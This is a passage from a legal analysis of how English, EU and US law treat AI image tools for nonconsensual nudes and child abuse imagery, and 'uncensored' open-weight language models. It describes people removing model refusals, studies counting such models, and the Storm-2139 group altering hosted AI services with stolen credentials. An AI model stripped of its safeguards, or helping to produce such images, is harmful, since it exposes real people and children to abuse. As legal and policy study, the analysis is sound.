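If the prosecution gets past that point, a company with weak filters will probably struggle with the defence, which requires it to have taken all reasonable steps. For example, a provider that filtered requests for "naked" pictures but ignored complaints about "transparent swimwear" has taken some reasonable steps but neglected an obvious one.

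Developers of open-weight models can take fewer steps. Before release, they can remove nude pictures from the training data, train the model to refuse, test whether users can easily reverse the refusals, and decide whether to release the weights at all. Afterwards, they can publish a safer version and stop distributing the old one, but they cannot check how people use existing copies. If courts always considered it a reasonable step to host the model instead of releasing it, the defence would rarely help a developer who publishes weights. It would be more natural to weigh the benefits of release against how easily people could misuse the model, and to judge the developer by what was known at the time of supply. But if every download from the developer's page is a new supply, a developer who leaves an old model there after better protections become available may lose the defence. The German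 lawyers consulted by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues reached a similar view about complicity.

The problem is worse for tools meant to make consensual nude images. A hosted service can verify the identity of the person in the photograph and record their consent, but a downloadable program can hardly do this reliably because the user can remove the check. So in practice the defence favours companies that keep such tools on their own servers.

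### The EU's ban

The EU put its ban in the AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems as products. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendment, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, "without that person's freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A second prohibition covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

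Read alone, those words could cover nearly every capable image model. A further paragraph, Article 5(1a), narrows them. A provider, meaning broadly whoever develops a system and markets it, breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- Generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

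The second situation makes the EU's position on weak filters much clearer than Britain's. A provider can break the EU ban if its general chatbot predictably undresses people in images on request, even if the provider didn't intend that use.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), introductory text that guides how courts interpret the law, list safeguards that might be adequate, including data cleaning, refusal training, output filters and systems for handling reports of abuse. These measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable ways around them. Providers should correct problems that come to light, but only through measures that are reasonable given how they released the system, for example as open source. A developer who no longer controls the copies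 should therefore not have to make corrections that are impossible.

The ban does not apply to cartoons of adults, virtual clothes-fitting that leaves intimate parts covered, or brightening an existing nude photograph. A person does not break the ban by using a poorly protected system for something else or by getting a prohibited image by accident. Under the recitals, the provider of a system intended to make intimate images with consent should distribute it in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and shown.

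The prohibition extends to providers outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that it binds anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established. The prohibition has less effect on private individuals, because the rules on use apply to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Whether a man commits an offence by nudifying a colleague's photograph at home therefore depends on national criminal law.

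The EU ban may also fail to cover some downloadable models, because the AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which usually needs other parts such as a user interface. A website that offers a finished nudification program is clearly supplying a system, and the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not apply to prohibited practices. A person who publishes only weights or an adapter may not be supplying a system. It is also unclear how much work counts as "significant technical modification". Choosing an adapter from a menu hardly seems significant, but training a new one might be, even if it takes less than an hour.

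### Why a market ban with fines differs from a crime

The penalties for breaking the EU ban are mainly financial. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that the limit is the higher of the two figures for most large companies but the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A large company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million, while a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €140,000. An operator who expects to earn more than that before the authorities act may treat the fine as a business cost.

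Prison is harder to treat that way, and under section 66I the person behind a small company can be jailed. Criminal law also lets the police arrest suspects and search their homes. But a prosecutor must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, one defendant at a time. A regulator can act against a company that is careless but not criminal, and can insist on better safeguards while the product is still on sale. Regulation is better suited to Grok than to an anonymous website that changes address whenever someone complains.

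The two laws also place the burden of proof differently. Under the AI Act, inadequate safeguards are part of what makes the provider's conduct unlawful, so an authority presumably has to prove that they were inadequate, whereas in England the accused has to prove that the safeguards were good enough. The EU recitals allow states to prosecute people whose conduct breaks both the ban and criminal law, provided they do not punish someone twice for the same thing.

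People find many of these tools mainly through app stores and search engines. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used its powers under the separate Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. It also opened a consultation, running until 8 January 2027, on draft guidelines about what the ban covers.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that the EU should go further. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography or similar material, and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to such material. That total includes old search results and websites authorities had already seized. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's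 portrait or biography beside links to nudification tools.

Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models. A gateway page contains no AI, so a ban on AI systems suits it poorly. Section 66I may fit better, because a service that facilitates the creation of fake images can itself count as a generator. A page that supplies the victim's photograph and the link to the tool arguably facilitates their creation.

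EU law could also require member states to create a tool offence for child abuse images. The 2011 directive, which was in force when the EU adopted the ban, requires states to punish people who produce, distribute or possess abuse material, but not people who only make a model that can produce it. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted to include AI systems designed or adapted mainly for child sexual abuse in a revised directive. This is close to the "primarily" test in the Budapest Convention, but the change could not become law unless the member states' governments agreed.

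### Downloadable models of real people

Many tools for making deepfakes are downloadable models rather than apps. *Deepfakes on Demand*, which Will Hawkins and two colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute published in 2025, examined the descriptions, tags and download counts of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, another website where people share image models. It identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict particular people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the variants depicted women, from international celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

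Many of the variants were adapters, and making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The study therefore casts doubt on any legal test that treats training an adapter as difficult. It does not show how many intimate images people made, because it analysed information about the models, not how people used them. Some people download an actor's likeness to make a joke or a film poster. But many of the variants had descriptions indicating that they were for sexual images, which would be strong evidence of purpose under section 66I. An adapter with no such signs would be a harder case, because it reproduces a face while the base model supplies the nudity.

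Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from the companies that process its payments. In July the news website 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. As with the booters, the ban removed the main marketplace but not the files. In Britain, Hugging Face would now lose its exemption as a host if it knowingly left a nudification adapter online.

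Australia has relied on regulation to reach these websites, while its criminal offences punish acts. Federal law punishes people who transmit sexual deepfakes with up to six years in prison, or seven if they also made or altered the image. Bailie adds that the state of Victoria has its own offence of producing or distributing them, with a maximum of three years. Australia regulates the tools through an industry standard, enforced by its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, that imposes safety duties on some AI services and on websites that distribute models. In November 2025, after raising concerns with Hugging Face, the regulator announced that the company had changed its terms. People who upload models, including those outside Australia, must now take steps to prevent their misuse for child abuse or pro-terrorist material, but this duty does not extend to fake intimate images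 of adults.

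## American bans and the protection of free speech

Several American states have passed laws against AI tools that make abuse images or fake nudes. Unlike Parliament, state legislatures are bound by the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and courts can strike down laws that conflict with it. This constraint affects laws on image-making tools more than laws on crowbars, because pictures are a form of speech and most are lawful.

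### State laws against the tools

Tennessee has the closest American counterpart to section 46A. Since 1 July 2025 it has been a crime there to knowingly make, share or keep software or other technology "designed for the purpose of creating" sexual material that involves a minor. The material must show the minor in sexual activity, or in a patently offensive simulation of it. The wording comes from *Senate Bill 741* (2025) as filed, and the Tennessee Courts describe the enacted law in nearly the same words.

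Tennessee's penalties are heavy. PolicyRisk's *Tennessee SB 0741*, a summary of the law, lists possession as a Class E felony, distribution as Class C and production as Class B. Those classes carry one to six, three to fifteen and eight to thirty years in prison, respectively. England's section 46A has a five-year maximum for all three. But Tennessee prosecutors must prove that the accused acted knowingly, whereas in England a possessor must prove his own ignorance.

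Minnesota has a civil law against services that create fake nudes. The legislature passed it in May 2026 by 197 votes to one, according to the state attorney general's press release, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The statute, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting users "nudify" pictures with it, or nudifying pictures for them. Nudifying means adding an intimate part that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would think it belonged to an identifiable individual. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their losses. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

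This ban is in some ways much wider than section 66I. It has no test of purpose, so it covers a general chatbot that undresses people on request. It also does not mention consent, so a provider can be liable even if the person in the picture asked for the image. The ban exempts tools that require the user's technical skill, defined as a "substantial application" of individual skill and judgment. Ordinary photo-editing software should therefore be exempt. A downloadable model is harder to classify, because loading it with an adapter takes some knowledge but not much.

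xAI, the company behind Grok, sued five days before the law took effect on 1 August. It called the law an overbroad ban on speech and on tools of visual expression, TechSpot reports, and calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion. It also objected that the definition of "intimate part" covers areas people routinely show in public, according to Fortune (2026). The statute borrows that definition from Minnesota's sexual assault law, which includes the inner thigh and the breast.

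Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification law on 31 July and again on 4 September. He found that xAI had failed to show irreparable harm and did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). Ticong's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (2026) reports that the company had already changed Grok in the state by then. An undated CBS News item, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, says that an appeals court sided with xAI and put the law on hold. The pause probably came after 4 September, since MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) described the law as enforceable that day. If the pause is still in place, Minnesota cannot enforce the ban.

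California and Texas also have laws aimed at the operators of nudification services, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. A separate Texas statute on AI, also civil and in force since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. A developer who can show any other purpose escapes it. The drafters of the Budapest Convention foresaw this problem when they rejected a test of exclusive criminal use.

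### Private possession and images of no real child

The constitutional difficulty begins with *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish a person merely for having obscene material at home. Police searching Stanley's home had found three reels of obscene film, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. Obscenity is a narrow class of sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect. Under the present test, the material must appeal to a prurient interest, show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious value. A state can ban its sale, but in the Court's view it has "no business" dictating what people read or watch at home.

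Sexual photographs of real children are an exception. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court let states ban their sale even when they are not obscene, because each picture is a record of a child's abuse and selling them encourages people to produce more. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this to possession at home, because Ohio was trying to protect the victims rather than control what Osborne thought.

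In 1996 Congress banned any sexual image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated images, whether or not it was obscene. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Court struck down that provision because the reasoning in *Ferber* and *Osborne* depended on the harm to real children. Congress responded in 2003 with an offence whose relevant part covers only obscene depictions but doesn't require that the child exist.

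That left open whether the government could punish someone for keeping obscene pictures of an imaginary child at home. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled on this question on 25 August 2026 in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Anderegg, a software engineer, installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and generated hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. Police traced him after Meta reported that an Instagram account had sent such images to a minor. He is charged with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring them to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit agreed.

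The government had argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that investigators could no longer tell the two apart. The Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002. It had left open the possibility of proving a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to abuse, but the government repeated its old arguments without new evidence, and the judges found the research they consulted inconclusive. Prosecutors also argued that the case involved interstate commerce because Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The court rejected this argument because Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too.

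The ruling in *Anderegg* covers only the possession at home of images that, as the government conceded, show no actual child. The other three charges remain, so the ruling does not establish a right to generate the images, let alone send them to anyone. It binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Two of the three judges said they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. They noted that a major dataset for training image models had contained hundreds of abuse images, so demand for AI images might increase demand for real ones.

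Others have called for the Supreme Court to act. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the scale of AI-generated material justifies reconsidering the 2002 decision. In November, Calvert (2026) was still urging the Court in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* to clarify the law.

### Banning a tool when some of its output is lawful

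Every image that a CSA image-generator is built to make is illegal in England, but an American state cannot assume the same. *Free Speech Coalition* does not protect a sexual image that uses a real child's face, because the Court left such altered pictures out of its ruling. Producing an obscene image of an imaginary child is a federal crime but, after *Anderegg*, keeping it at home may not be. If a sexual image is not obscene and involves no real child, it is legal to make, keep and publish.

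A ban on the model restricts some protected speech along with the crimes. American courts can strike down a whole statute as overbroad if it punishes a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may lawfully punish. Tennessee's law is open to this challenge because the part covering "sexual activity" does not mention obscenity.

A state's answer would be strongest for supply, because the Supreme Court held in 1973 that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to have someone sell or give it to you. A ban on possession would be harder to defend. The state could argue that *Stanley* protects reading and watching, and that a program is neither a book nor a film. A defendant could reply that banning the means of expression also restricts expression, and could cite the Court's 1983 decision striking down a special Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that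 newspapers used, although the tax did not mention what they printed. The state's better argument is that producing the obscene images is still a crime, so the tool has a criminal use even if its owner may keep the results. That argument would fail if the courts extended *Stanley* to people who generate images at home for themselves.

Even a valid ban might not cover Anderegg's conduct. The components he added let the model draw genitals, a feature that makers of adult images also want, so a Tennessee prosecutor might struggle to prove that anyone designed them for abuse images. In England, adding them to make abuse images could amount to adapting the program under section 46A.

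Minnesota's ban has the advantage of protecting identifiable people. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) suggested that it should be easier to defend than California's restrictions on election deepfakes, much of which a court blocked, because those touched political speech. But the lack of a consent requirement is a serious weakness. In 2020, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a state law against sharing real intimate images partly because the law covered only images shared without consent.

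### When computer code counts as speech

A program may also be speech in its own right. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a government licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) the Ninth Circuit held by two to one that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. It reasoned that programmers express ideas in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

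In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that courts should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it.

In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered whether a federal ban on tools for breaking digital locks violated the First Amendment. Eric Corley's magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, and later linked to other sites that carried it. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against both the posting and the links. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not the information its code conveyed. Under that test, a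 law must serve a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A law aimed at the content of speech usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the state must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

Defense Distributed has fought the longest of these disputes, over files for 3D-printing guns. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend federal export controls on the files, citing national security, and did not decide whether the files were protected speech. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The company challenged that law too, and in 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its case. The court reasoned that whether the First Amendment covers code depends on what the particular code expresses and how people use it, and that the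 company had not alleged enough about its files.

### Whether model weights are speech

One argument for protecting weights is that developers exercise editorial control when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. Barthold (2026) makes this argument in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as expression. On this view, publishing a model is like publishing an anthology. Barthold also invokes the public's right to receive information, whatever its source.

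The comparison is weaker for weights than for a curated feed. Justice Barrett, concurring in *Moody*, asked whether a decision left to an AI system still reflects a human's expressive choice. A developer chooses the training data but not the billions of numbers that result, and could not say what most of them mean. *Junger* relied on the fact that programmers read one another's source code. Nobody reads weights that way, although researchers study them and publish them so that others can check their findings. The Third Circuit's approach would require a developer to show what a particular file communicates and to whom. A scientist who releases weights with a paper on how image models store information could show this more easily than someone who anonymously uploads an adapter.

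A state would also argue, as in *Corley*, that it is regulating what the weights do. But an image model differs from the earlier cases because it makes pictures, whereas DeCSS unlocked a disc and a gun file makes a gun. A law that bans a model because of the pictures it produces is hard to describe as content-neutral, so xAI's complaint about "tools of visual expression" is serious. The complaint can succeed even if weights are not speech, because the pictures users make with them are speech.

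Some bans would be valid even if courts treated weights as speech. The First Amendment does not protect speech that is an integral part of a crime, and a seller who offers customers an adapter for making images of real children is much like someone who sells instructions for a planned burglary. Whether weights count as speech matters most for general-purpose models, where the state would have to justify restricting a great deal of lawful expression to prevent a small amount of crime.

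### Vague words and drug paraphernalia

A criminal law can also be unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it lets the police enforce it as they please. American courts have considered whether the words "designed" and "primarily intended" are too vague in cases about pipes, bongs and other drug paraphernalia, most of which could also be used to smoke tobacco.

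In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a village required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance against a shop that challenged it before any prosecution. It took "designed" to mean the features the manufacturer had given the item, and "marketed" to mean how the shop deliberately displayed and advertised it. But it said that a law threatening free speech has to be clearer than an ordinary business regulation. If model weights are speech, a ban on models will therefore need more precise wording than a ban on drug pipes.

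*Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994) concerned a federal crime of selling items "primarily intended or designed for use" with drugs. The Court read "primarily intended" objectively, to mean an item's likely use rather than the seller's purpose. The seller must still know that customers in general are likely to use the item with drugs. The Court found that the statute was not too vague, partly because it named typical items and listed factors for courts to weigh, such as instructions, advertising, lawful uses and expert testimony.

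Tennessee's legislators used much the same method. According to PolicyRisk, courts there must weigh the defendant's statements, any abuse material found, instructions or advertisements for the tool, its actual lawful uses and expert evidence. These factors suit an adapter trained on abuse images and advertised on an offenders' forum, but they give less guidance on a general-purpose model. In *Posters 'N' Things* the Court acknowledged that scales, razor blades and mirrors raise more serious concerns because they have many lawful uses, and it left open how the statute would apply to a legitimate merchant who sold only those items. A developer of a general image model is closer to that merchant than to a shop owner who sells bongs.

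### The contrast with English law

Gullon-Scott (2026) writes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that *Anderegg* came from a "constitutional architecture that has no real counterpart in the United Kingdom". English law punishes possession of a realistic or drawn abuse image, even at home and even if the child shown does not exist. Someone who did what prosecutors accuse Anderegg of doing could be convicted in England of making and possessing the images. Once section 72 is in force, he could also be convicted of possessing the program he had adapted.

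The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and free expression, but the state may restrict both by law where that is necessary and proportionate, for instance to prevent crime or protect other people's rights. An English court would therefore ask how much a tool offence restricts lawful expression and whether the reasons justify it. No fixed rule would exempt possession at home. If the court found the offence disproportionate, it could try to interpret it more narrowly, as the House of Lords did with the reverse burden in *Lambert*. If that failed, the higher courts could declare the statute incompatible with the Convention, but it would stay in force until Parliament or ministers changed it.

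## How existing offences apply to fine-tuned and safeguard-stripped models

No English court appears to have decided whether a fine-tuned or safeguard-stripped model falls within any tool offence. The conclusions below therefore rest on inference from the wording of the statutes and from decisions about other objects, such as petrol cans and deleted photographs. They concern six people. One man keeps an ordinary image model, and another keeps an adapter for making child abuse images. A publisher releases an image model trained on adult pornography. A researcher removes the refusals from a language model that writes text and computer code, then publishes it. A criminal sells the researcher's model, and an office worker downloads it out of curiosity.

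### How many modified models people share

The safeguards in downloadable weights are easy to remove, and many people remove them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies, most of which other users had compressed to run on home computers. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

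At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Three accounts made more than half of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of its models are still circulating.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on the same website. The site had flagged only 16.5% of the uncensored models as unsuitable for some audiences. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, but a few very popular ones account for much of that, and even the tenth most popular had more than 2.5 million.

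10a Labs searched GitHub, a code-sharing website, to find out what people do with these models, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend one. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs 16%. It classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve lawful or harmful ends.

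These figures are rough. A language model did the sorting and no human checked its accuracy. The totals count web pages, so the same weights may appear several times. They also leave out everyone who runs a model privately, so the 25% is not an estimate of what share of users commit crimes.

### Criminal purpose and mere permissiveness

Training an image model on pictures of child abuse gives it a criminal purpose, because the training improves it at one task and performing that task is a crime. Removing a language model's refusals, by contrast, doesn't teach it anything about fraud or hacking. The model could already write a convincing letter from a bank, and the only change is that it no longer refuses to.

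Phrases such as "made or adapted" and "designed or adapted" depend on what an alteration was for. They easily cover an abuse adapter, but applying them to a model that has merely become more permissive stretches their meaning. Altering a van is roughly comparable. A smuggler who builds a hidden compartment into a van has adapted it for smuggling. An owner who removes the speed limiter has made the van more useful to a getaway driver, but also to a courier in a hurry, and few people would say he had adapted it for robbery.

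Models refuse some lawful requests, such as a thriller writer's questions about poison, so removing their refusals does more than help with harm. A prosecutor could argue otherwise, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs leans towards that view, pointing out that even the people who built the ambiguous applications deliberately chose a model without safeguards. But the statutes also require a link to a particular kind of crime. Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 covers a supplier who knows that an article was designed or adapted for fraud, and a person who removes every refusal at once has not singled out fraud.

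The distinction depends on the aim of the alteration, not the technique. If someone removed only a model's refusals about phishing emails, that choice would be good evidence of a criminal purpose.

Security software raised a similar problem before AI models did. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security professionals use to simulate attacks on a network. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's legal actions, describes how "cracked" copies became a favourite of ransomware gangs. Cracking a program removes the seller's control over who uses it without changing what the program does. In April 2023 Microsoft and Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, obtained a court order against the infrastructure hosting the cracked copies. The order dealt with criminal distribution and did not make the program itself illegal.

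### Keeping or publishing an image model

Suppose a man keeps an unmodified general image model on his laptop. The closest offence is possessing a CSA image-generator under section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. He knowingly possesses the program, but the prosecution fails because nobody made or adapted it for creating abuse images. It would probably make no difference if the developer had carelessly left some abuse images in the training data, because the developer would still not have made the model for that purpose.

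Someone who plans to make abuse images with a model that nobody made for that purpose probably commits no tool offence by possessing it. Section 46A depends on what the model was made for, not on what its present owner intends. Section 6 of the Fraud Act does depend on intention, and covers any article that a person intends for fraud, altered or not. If he kept the same model to forge utility bills, he would be guilty under that section.

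Even if a model is not itself a CSA image-generator, the offence could cover material that a user prepares specially to produce abuse images with it. For example, a saved file of requests that he wrote for this purpose is "information in electronic form". If a court found that he made the file to facilitate the creation of such images, the file would be a CSA image-generator. The police would therefore need to look for saved requests, settings and messages as well as pictures.

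The man who keeps an adapter trained to depict child abuse is in a much worse position, although he has never run it. Once section 72 of the 2026 Act is in force, possessing the adapter will be an offence under section 46A unless he proves a defence. The main doubt is whether he could prove ignorance. If he claims he did not know what the adapter was, the fact that he never ran it gives him some support. Evidence that he searched for its name, paid its maker or visited a page describing it would probably defeat the claim.

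An adapter's purpose is not always so clear. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, some offenders train models on the likeness of a specific child, and the photographs they use may be innocent. Suppose a grandmother trains an adapter on holiday pictures of her grandson to print him a storybook, then posts the adapter online. A stranger downloads it to make abuse images. The grandmother did not make it for that use, so on the most natural reading of section 46A, the stranger does not possess a CSA image-generator.

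If the stranger had trained an identical adapter for his own purpose, he would be guilty of making it. Two identical files can therefore have a different legal status depending on the evidence about their makers. The stranger would still commit a more serious crime as soon as he made an image, but until then the police might have no offence to charge him with.

Suppose a publisher trains a general image model on pornography featuring consenting adults and posts the weights. Some users then use the model to make fake nudes of colleagues, which is an act offence if the colleagues did not consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought that offence into force on 6 February 2026.

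For the publisher, the closest offence is supplying a nudification tool under section 66I. He has supplied a program, but it is unclear whether a reasonable person would consider that he supplied it for making fake intimate images. The model was made to produce nude pictures of people who do not exist, and such pictures are not purported intimate images of anyone. If the circumstances show nothing more, he is probably not guilty, even though he could have predicted the misuse.

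That result could change if the download page included sample pictures of a recognisable actress or instructions for adding a real person's face. Either would suggest that he was also supplying the model for making fake nudes. He would then have to prove that he had taken all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent, which is difficult for someone who has given the weights away.

Section 66I came into force on 29 June 2026, so a publisher who posted the file in 2025 would not be liable under it if he had taken the page down by then. If he left the page up, a court would probably treat it as a continuing offer to supply and each later download as a new supply. He could then commit the offence without touching the model again.

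Other users might make abuse images of children with the same model. The publisher would be guilty under section 46A only if somebody had made or adapted the model for that use too, and a training set containing only adults is good evidence that nobody had. An announcement on an offenders' forum would be strong evidence against him. An English prosecutor who relied on complicity could also use the model's stated purpose of nudity as evidence of intention, as in the German analysis by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. Under *Jogee*, however, proof that the publisher foresaw the misuse would not be enough for complicity.

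### Publishing, selling or keeping a language model without refusals

Suppose a researcher removes the refusals from an open-weight language model and posts the result with technical notes, but does not say what it is for. The closest offence is in section 3A(2) of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers supplying an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking. The offence has no defence for research.

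Whether the researcher is guilty depends on what he believed and, as with the free network scanner, on whether "likely" refers to each copy or to all the copies together. If 15,000 people download the model, which is close to the average in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, and one in a thousand of them uses it for hacking, he can expect about 15 hackers. On the better reading, "likely" refers to each copy, so he is not guilty.

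The 25% figure from 10a Labs does not prove that the researcher knew a quarter of such models' uses were malicious, though a prosecutor might argue that it does. It is a proportion of applications, not downloads, and includes fraud and offensive content as well as hacking. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators, while 257 were cybersecurity tools, some of which a security tester could use lawfully. The figure also covers uncensored models in general, and a model that writes poor code would be of little use to a hacker.

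Evidence about this particular researcher would be more useful. His messages might show whom he expected to use the model. If he gave it only to a few colleagues, he had less reason to expect misuse than if he posted it publicly. Failing to state its purpose proves little on its own, and labelling it "for research only" would not help him if his emails showed a different purpose. If users then write on the download page that they are breaking into networks with the model and he leaves it up, he will find it harder to deny that he believed misuse was likely.

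Other charges are weaker. Section 7 of the Fraud Act would require proof that he intended the model for fraud or knew that somebody had adapted it for fraud. Prosecutors could rely on the Serious Crime Act 2007 if he believed that users *would* commit crimes with it, but he would have a defence if he proved that he acted reasonably. Oddly, this defence applies to the charge with the heavier potential sentence but not to a section 3A charge, which carries a maximum of two years.

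The seller advertises the researcher's model unchanged on a crime forum as a tool for fraud and hacking. He is probably guilty under section 7 of offering to supply an article intending it to be used for fraud, and of the equivalent offence under section 3A. Neither offence requires him to have altered the model. He commits both when he posts the advert, even if the only person who replies is an undercover police officer. The maximum sentence is ten years, under the Fraud Act.

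A seller's advert is the main evidence that he intended to help criminals, and real sellers' adverts leave little doubt about who their customers are. *'MessiahGPT' AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes an uncensored service marketed to cybercriminals. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found another for sale by subscription. A seller might claim that his advert was a lie and that he only meant to cheat his customers. If the jury believed him, it would find that he did not intend to help them, but he would have admitted to defrauding them.

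Charging money does not in itself show a criminal purpose. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored model and openly sells access to it alongside ordinary AI models. Customers can use the uncensored model for fiction or security work. The company is much closer to the researcher than to the seller, unless its messages show that it was trying to attract criminals.

If the seller offers only hosted access, it is less certain that his customers receive an "article", because neither statute's definition of the term mentions a service, whereas section 46A does. If a court decided that they had received no article, prosecutors could rely on the Serious Crime Act, or on any program or set of instructions that the seller himself had made for fraud.

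The office worker reads about the researcher's model and downloads it out of curiosity to see how it responds. The closest offences are possessing an article for use in fraud, under section 6 of the Fraud Act, and obtaining one to use for hacking, under section 3A(3). Neither applies, because each requires a criminal intention and the office worker is only curious. English law has no offence of simply possessing a safeguard-stripped language model.

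His requests to the model would be the obvious evidence of his intent, but he may well ask for a phishing email just to check whether the refusals are gone. A list of customers' email addresses in the same folder would suggest that he meant to send the email. Buying the model on the crime forum would also count against him, though journalists and security researchers buy things there too. If he decides a month later to use the model for fraud, he commits the section 6 offence from that day, because he still possesses it.

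### Actions against AI services sold for crime

The best-known legal action over altered AI concerns a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of the defendants, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that members of the group used customers' stolen credentials to enter hosted AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold access with instructions for making harmful content, including fake intimate images of celebrities.

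This was a civil action, although Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the matter to American and foreign police. Microsoft's list of its actions up to June 2026 includes the seizure of the group's web domains but no conviction.

Microsoft's allegations concern a hosted service, so the group did not need a modified copy of any weights. On those allegations, the simplest English charge would be based on the stolen credentials. Entering a service with someone else's credentials is unauthorised access under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, and a program built to do it is an article for that offence under section 3A. Prosecutors could prove the case without arguing about what it means to remove a safeguard.

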